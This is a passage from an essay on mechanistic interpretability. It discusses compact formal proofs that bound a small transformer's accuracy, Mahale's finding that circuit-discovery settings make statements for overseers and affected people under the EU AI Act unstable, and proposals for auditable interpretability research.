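The researchers studied one model closely and checked that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. For most people, "it attends to the largest number and copies it" would be enough explanation. This leaves out small effects of position and a weak direct path from the last number to the output. It also leaves out that copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, which matters for only about 0.01%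 of sequences.

They then devised 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a calculation that uses a model's weights to produce a lower bound on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any model with this design. A complete proof consists of the argument and a record of every step in the calculation for one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy.

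The paper gives the arguments and the results, but not the full records that a proof checker would need. It also leaves the difference between exact arithmetic and computer rounding to future work.

### One proof, step by step

The tightest bound, apart from checking every input, comes from what they call the cubic proof. Its length grows with the cube of the number of values each input can take. Consider the sequences that end in 31 and contain 60 once as their largest number. The 60 can be in any of the first three positions, and the other two positions can each hold any number from 0 to 59. That makes 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 sequences. The proof deals with them as follows:

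1. Split the model's output into the part that comes through the attention head and the part that comes directly from the last number. Calculate tables of both parts in advance.
2. Take each number from 0 to 59 in turn and suppose that it fills both remaining positions, as in 20, 60, 20, 31. Use the tables to check that 60 still gets the highest score, even with the least favourable effects of position.
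3. List the numbers that pass. Suppose there are 58.
4. Count every sequence whose two remaining numbers are both on the list. There are 3 × 58 × 58 = 10,092.
5. Repeat this for every other largest number, last number and number of remaining positions. Add up the counts and divide by 16.8 million.

The fourth step relies on a theorem. If the model is right when 20 fills the remaining positions, and right when 45 does, then it is also right for any mixture of 20 and 45. Roughly, this is because the attention head averages the contributions of the numbers it attends to, and an average can't be worse than its worst member. The full proof is more complicated because changing one number also changes how much attention the others get.

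Sixty checks are therefore enough for 10,092 sequences. The whole calculation needs about 180,000 checks, and with the tables each one takes little computation. The calculation uses about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every sequence, and it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Most of the shortfall is sequences that the models get right but the proof counts as wrong because a less favourable case failed.

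### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages between parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The sub-cubic proofs never handle the largest number, the last number and a third number all at once. They handle two at a time and take the worst case over the other, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose that when the last number is large, one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's lead and another part subtracts 10, and that neither does anything when the last number is small. The combined effect is always zero, but bounding each part separately gives a worst case of 0 for the first and −10 for the second, for a total of −10.

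Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. This works well if the first part stays close to its average, and they knew from studying the model which parts vary little. The change doubled the guarantee with about the same number of operations.

They also tried to measure how much understanding each proof uses by counting the quantities it has to look up because its assumptions about the model don't determine them. The proof that checks every input has about a billion of these, the cubic proof has 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs have 4,000 to 8,000. They didn't understand how the weights implement copying, and they couldn't find a much shorter way to deal with it.

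Some of the proofs replace the model's attention scores with the main pattern in those scores, in which larger numbers get more attention. Bounds also tended to be tighter when this pattern was more faithful to the model's real scores, even among proofs of the same kind. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation is moderate and all the models share one tiny design.

Across all the strategies, however, proofs based on more understanding gave looser bounds, because that understanding was used to leave more out. A loose bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation unless we compare it with bounds from proofs of similar length.

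### Errors too small to mention

An effect that a human reader can safely ignore can ruin a proof. Suppose the loan network had 150 more yes-or-no inputs. Of these, 75 each raise the total by 0.01 when their value is 1, and the other 75 each lower it by 0.01. We want to prove that the network still approves everyone with a = b = 1, whose total would be at least 4 without these inputs.

If each extra input has a 50% chance of being 1, independently of the others, together they typically change the total by about 0.06, so an explanation for human readers would leave them out. But a proof that uses only the fact that each effect is at most 0.01 in either direction has to allow for a drop of 1.5. That leaves a total of 2.5, which is below the threshold of 3, so the proof fails. Looking up the direction of each effect makes the proof 150 steps longer, but we then need to allow for a drop of only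 0.75, and the proof succeeds.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). The score rises by about 7 from each number to the next. In the model they studied most closely, they removed the main patterns and found that what remained could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. But they had to multiply out the matrices to find this figure, which takes too much computation for the shortest proofs.

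| How they bounded the remaining error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Multiply all the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply only some of them | 7.9 |
| Deal with them one at a time | 97 |
| Multiply together a single measure of each matrix's size | 2,732 |

An error of 97 is about 14 times the difference in score between neighbouring numbers, so a proof that uses this bound can't rule out that the model pays more attention to 46 than to 60. When the researchers handled the matrices one at a time, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 32%. The last bound is useless because it is larger than the difference in score between 0 and 63.

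The remaining errors look much like noise. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the four matrices with random ones of similar size, the largest error averaged 1.31. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from one layer to the next, and suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens. A person might find such an argument convincing, but a proof checker could confirm only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions about what is typical.

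### How far the method reaches

The cubic proof remains practical for longer inputs. Checking every sequence of 20 numbers would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 99.5%. The proofs also give a separate bound for each group of inputs, so someone could recalculate the guarantee for a different mix of inputs, such as the flagged applicants an auditor cares about, though the new bound might be looser.

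The method is harder to apply to larger models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a one-layer transformer with an MLP. The model adds two numbers and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but could only confirm what happened in between by trying every input.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve:

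∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The integral runs from −π to π, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Each neuron has its own φ, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The actual error in this approximation was 3% to 5%. A proof whose length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers could only guarantee an error of at most 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% is informative, but these are far above the actual error. Yip and colleagues explain that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

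They also found that a small part of the signal, which a simpler account would leave out, helps the network produce the right answer. The main mechanism separates the right answer from the others only weakly for certain pairs of numbers. Each neuron also carries a weaker signal, usually at twice its main frequency, that strengthens the right answer for those pairs. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be a mechanism nobody has recognised yet.

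A failed proof can also reveal that an explanation is wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained bounds for a large fraction of the models it examined, and many of the rest turned out not to fit the proposed explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced them.

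*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models using programs that verify neural networks. These programs can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous range of inputs, which ordinary tests can't do. But a circuit can agree perfectly with a model that is often wrong, so the guarantee doesn't show that the model is accurate.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks for modular addition almost surely become perfectly accurate as their width approaches infinity. Because the theorem covers an idealised mechanism, it guarantees nothing about any trained network. None of these works provides a compact proof about a general-purpose language model, and Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale to one.

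### One account or two

Defenders of the single-model view can point out that the human explanation and the proofs came from the same investigation. The researchers found that the models attend to large numbers and copy them. They could explain this to human readers in a sentence, and they also used it to decide which cases a proof could combine.

Buijsman gives a philosophical reason to expect this in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. He argues that a network is a mathematical object that a computer merely implements, and that intervening on it means finding out how one quantity depends on another. If so, "this applicant would get the loan with the flag" and "the network approves everyone with a = b = 1" are statements about the same function. We can accept this point even if we call the network causal, because its causal model and the theorem use the same rules.

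Pluralists can reply that neither account contains the other, since the human account leaves out errors that the proof has to bound, and the cubic proof contains little of the human account. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that until they reach the shortest proofs, they have hardly said what the model is doing. Even there, the proof didn't need one fact they had noticed, that attention rises almost in a straight line with the size of the number. An engineer given only the 95% guarantee would learn very little about how the model works.

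I think the single-model view is stronger for these small networks. One account could describe the mechanism and give a limit on every remaining error. A person could read the mechanism and skip the limits, while a proof checker could verify everything. But if the errors in a large network have no structure that anyone can describe briefly, that account might be nearly as long as the weights. People would then get a short explanation with no proof that the omitted parts are harmless.

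### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, complete formal proofs were rare partly because they took people so long to write. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages. The Lean version took 24 days to produce and has about 43.1 million lines, roughly 2,900 for each page of the original. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel, the program that verifies proofs, checked every logical step.

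The translation also exposed gaps that human readers had let through. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough to need resolving.

For neural networks, AI agents could do the same for the mathematical argument in a compact proof. This would save a lot of work, especially because the argument applies to every model of the same design. If the lender retrained its network without changing the design, someone would need to repeat only the calculation.

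But the calculation doesn't get any shorter because an AI wrote the argument. Its length depends on the network and the proof strategy. For a network with a billion weights, a proof that used each weight only once would still need at least a billion steps. Formalisation also tends to make proofs longer. As Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports, Claude took 11 days to produce that many lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. (The 129 pages rely on a great deal of earlier mathematics, so much of the difference isn't padding.)

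Shortening the calculation requires finding structure in the network that lets a proof handle many cases at once. AI agents might find such structure, perhaps even in errors that now look like noise, but neither of these Lean projects tried. If the structure were too complicated for people to follow, it would help the proof checker but not the human reader.

People can use a theorem without reading its proof, as long as someone checks that the formal statement means what they think it means. They also need to know what the theorem leaves out. For example, the theorem about applicants with a = b = 1 doesn't cover applicants whose result depends on postcode.

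## Statements for overseers and affected people drawn from the same circuits

A proof checker works with theorems, but most people who deal with an AI system receive statements in ordinary language. Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) is the most direct test discussed here of whether one analysis of a network can supply such statements both to a person who oversees the system and to a person affected by its decisions. Mahale took these two recipients from the EU's AI Act.

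### What the AI Act requires for each recipient

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys the loan network from a software company is a deployer. The provider's technical documentation must cover the system's general logic. Annex IV, in the European Commission's text, also requires an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs. *Article 14* of the same text requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

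The European Commission's *Article 86* text gives affected people a different right, to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions.

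The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, shows no change to the wording of Article 14, Article 86 or Annex IV, although smaller companies may now submit their documentation in a simplified form.

The amendments postponed the duties on documentation and oversight, so those duties don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

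Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page, because the EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the amended Act covers systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027.

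None of these provisions mentions circuits. Mahale's question is what would happen if a provider used them as evidence.

### From one circuit to two statements

Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying who received something, which Chen and colleagues also used. The model has 32,491 connections under the definition in the study. A search method estimates how much each connection matters to the output and keeps the most important ones as a circuit. Before running it, an analyst has to choose seven settings:

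| Setting | Options that worked |
|---|---|
| The objective for scoring connections | 6 |
| What replaces the value of a removed connection | 7 |
| Which altered sentences supply the replacement values | 4 |
| The variant of the prompts | 2 |
| The sample of prompts | 5 |
| The measure of a circuit's quality | 4 |
| The threshold a circuit has to meet | 3 |

Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Every run with a seventh scoring objective crashed because of an error in the software library.

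Two of the seven ways to replace a value don't use altered sentences. The other five can each use any of the four kinds of altered sentence, which makes 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. With six scoring objectives, two prompt variants and five samples, that gives 6 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,320 searches. Each search has 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of quality measure and threshold, for a total of 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, and half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less.

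Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement for each recipient. The overseer's statement gives whether most of the circuit lies in early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The affected person's statement begins with the part of the input that mattered most. Each statement comes at three levels of detail, and the finer versions add to the coarser ones without contradicting them.

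A language model might have produced more readable statements, but its wording could vary between runs. With fixed code, any difference between two statements must come from the circuits. Before running the main experiment, Mahale also set the criteria for success and failure and drafted an abstract for each outcome.

### How often the statements differ

The main result is the flip rate, which is the chance that two different combinations of settings, picked at random, lead to different statements:

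F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1).

Here N is the number of combinations that produced a statement, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and the sum runs over the different statements.

| Recipient and level of detail | Different statements | Flip rate | Share of the commonest statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, coarse | 3 | 57% | 48% |
| Overseer, medium | 9 | 73% | 41% |
| Overseer, fine | 12 | 77% | 41% |
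| Affected person, coarse | 2 | 40% | 73% |
| Affected person, medium | 4 | 66% | 49% |
| Affected person, fine | 8 | 67% | 48% |

The coarsest statement for an affected person has only two versions, so its flip rate of 40%, though the lowest, is not much better than the 50% an analyst would get by tossing a coin. Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know which part of their application mattered, but the answer here often depends on settings they will never hear about.

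At the medium level, the most common statement for overseers is that the behaviour lies mostly in early layers and is distributed (41% of combinations). The next most common is that it lies mostly in late layers and is sparse (28%). Mahale regards these as contradictory, and they would certainly lead an overseer to inspect opposite ends of the network.

The two statements may be easier to reconcile than they look, though. Of the circuits the code labels distributed, 84% lie mostly in early layers, while 74% of the sparse ones lie mostly in late layers. Perhaps a few strong connections near the output produce much of the behavior, and many weaker ones earlier in the network contribute to it. Both statements would then be partly right, but each would mislead an overseer by leaving out how many connections the analyst kept. Mahale didn't test this explanation.

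Having every analyst use the same value for one setting doesn't solve the problem. Standardizing the measure of quality has the largest effect, but the overseer's flip rate is still 59%. Standardizing any other single setting leaves it between 70% and 73%.

Fixing either the way the analyst replaces removed values or the choice of altered sentences leaves at least 70% of pairs of statements different. A standards body that looked only at the circuits could easily make the mistake of standardising these settings first, because together they account for 79% of the variation in circuit size.

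The code sets cutoffs between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed". The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% under nine other sets of cutoffs, which suggests that Mahale's choice didn't produce the result.

### The effect of circuit size

Many of the differences arise because some settings produce much larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the overseer's flip rate fell from 73% to 27%. The flip rate was almost the same when the statement named only the layers, so the words for size don't cause the flips.

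This 27% is an average of two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all led to the same statement. Without them, two circuits of equal size lead to different statements about 45% of the time, an average we recalculated from Mahale's figures.

An overseer would also learn very little from the statement that the largest circuits agree on, because large random sets of connections give the same one. Mahale ran the same code on random sets and found that those with 1,000 or more connections always gave a single statement, because they touched every attention head and MLP in the model.

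The method's circuits compare better with random ones when the circuits are small. With ten connections, the flip rate was 45% for the method's circuits and 73% for random ones. Mahale acknowledges that the circuits carry some information about the network, but it is not enough to make the statements reliable.

### Could the circuits be variants of one mechanism?

One objection is that different circuits may capture the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying words. If so, the flip rate would only reflect which variant the search happened to return.

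Mahale replies that such variants should get the same examples right and wrong. On average, two circuits agreed in this sense on 60% of examples, but some agreement is bound to happen by chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

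A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The circuits' kappa was 0.015, and it was below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that they share no mechanism. A third of them have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Circuits that do no better than guessing will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the full model uses. On the same task, Chen and colleagues found 11 connections that together were right more than 90% of the time, so many of Mahale's smallest circuits probably missed the important connections.

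The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a small number of mistakes. Two circuits could share a core and still make different mistakes because their other connections differ. The measure also requires both circuits to answer the same examples, and one of the seven settings changes which prompts the analyst samples. A replication should make sure that this doesn't lower the score.

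Even if the circuits share a mechanism, an overseer still reads either that the behaviour is in the early layers or that it is in the late ones, and neither statement describes what the circuits have in common. A shared mechanism would be a reason to base statements on the connections that most circuits share, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

Mahale also expected the statements to differ more often than the circuits' answers, which would mean the wording exaggerated the real differences. Overall they did, by 33 percentage points. But at six of the ten circuit sizes, the gap was below the preset 10-point threshold, and at five of those the answers differed more often than the statements. Mahale warns that the overall figure alone would mislead readers.

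The study has other important limits. It is by one author and covers one small model and one simple task, with no real decision and no affected person. More than half of the combinations produced no statement. Almost every combination produced a statement under one measure of quality, comprehensiveness, but only 22% did under another, sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the statements instead of the planned 25%, and a more even mixture might have given a different flip rate. Mahale has published a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper came out.

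### A rule for filing statements

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a provider may file a statement of this kind with a regulator:

π* ≥ 1 − α.

π* is the share of defensible settings that lead to the commonest statement, and α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With α = 0.2, at least 80% of the settings must give the same statement. The overseer's medium-level statement reaches 41%. None of the six kinds of statement passes, and the best reaches 73%.

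To apply the rule, a provider would list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the code that turns circuits into statements. It would then report π*, the flip rate, and how many combinations it had to discard. The rule is practical because the regulator wouldn't have to decide which settings are correct, a question the field hasn't settled.

A provider could satisfy the rule easily by listing very few settings, so someone independent would have to check the list. An uninformative statement can also pass. If a provider considered only circuits with at least 5,000 connections, every setting in this experiment would give the same statement and π* would be 100%, but large random sets of connections would do just as well. A regulator should therefore also ask how often random circuits lead to the same statement. Even then, the rule measures only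 whether analysts agree, and they could all be wrong.

### One base, two unreliable statements

In the experiment, fixed code produced statements for both overseers and affected people from each circuit, without a separate analysis for either audience. The single-model view would work roughly this way in practice, but a circuit is only a partial model of the network, and many of these circuits were poor models.

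But the circuit can change with the analyst's settings, and so can both statements drawn from it. If an overseer and a refused applicant find that their statements are consistent, they might take this as confirmation, even though both came from the same circuit. To find out whether the statements hold under different settings, they would need statements from a separate analysis that uses those settings.

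This result doesn't support the pluralist view either, because separate explanations for each recipient wouldn't help if they came from equally unstable circuits.

Published research has the same problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. A company or regulator that read only one of the first two would not have known that the other contradicted it.

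Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. Over time, the community would turn the most useful lessons into guidelines. Some of their early examples would have been useful here, such as running a method on random models and checking whether the results change with different prompts. They also warn that the choice of metric can change which components appear important. In Mahale's experiment, the quality measure was the most influential setting.

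They also propose recording which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert everyone who follows them. Such a record would show that the statements given to the overseer and the applicant depend on the same circuit and on the settings that produced it. If researchers later found a flaw in one of those settings, both people could learn that their statements were in doubt.

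This would partly address the problem Zhu and colleagues identified, that people keep relying on an explanation after its evidence has come into question, but it wouldn't make the circuits more stable. The proposal is also at an early stage. Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered the users the platform needs, and they expect thorough checks to become too expensive for the largest models. They intend the guidelines as minimum requirements and warn against treating them as a checklist, because a study could satisfy every item and still be wrong.
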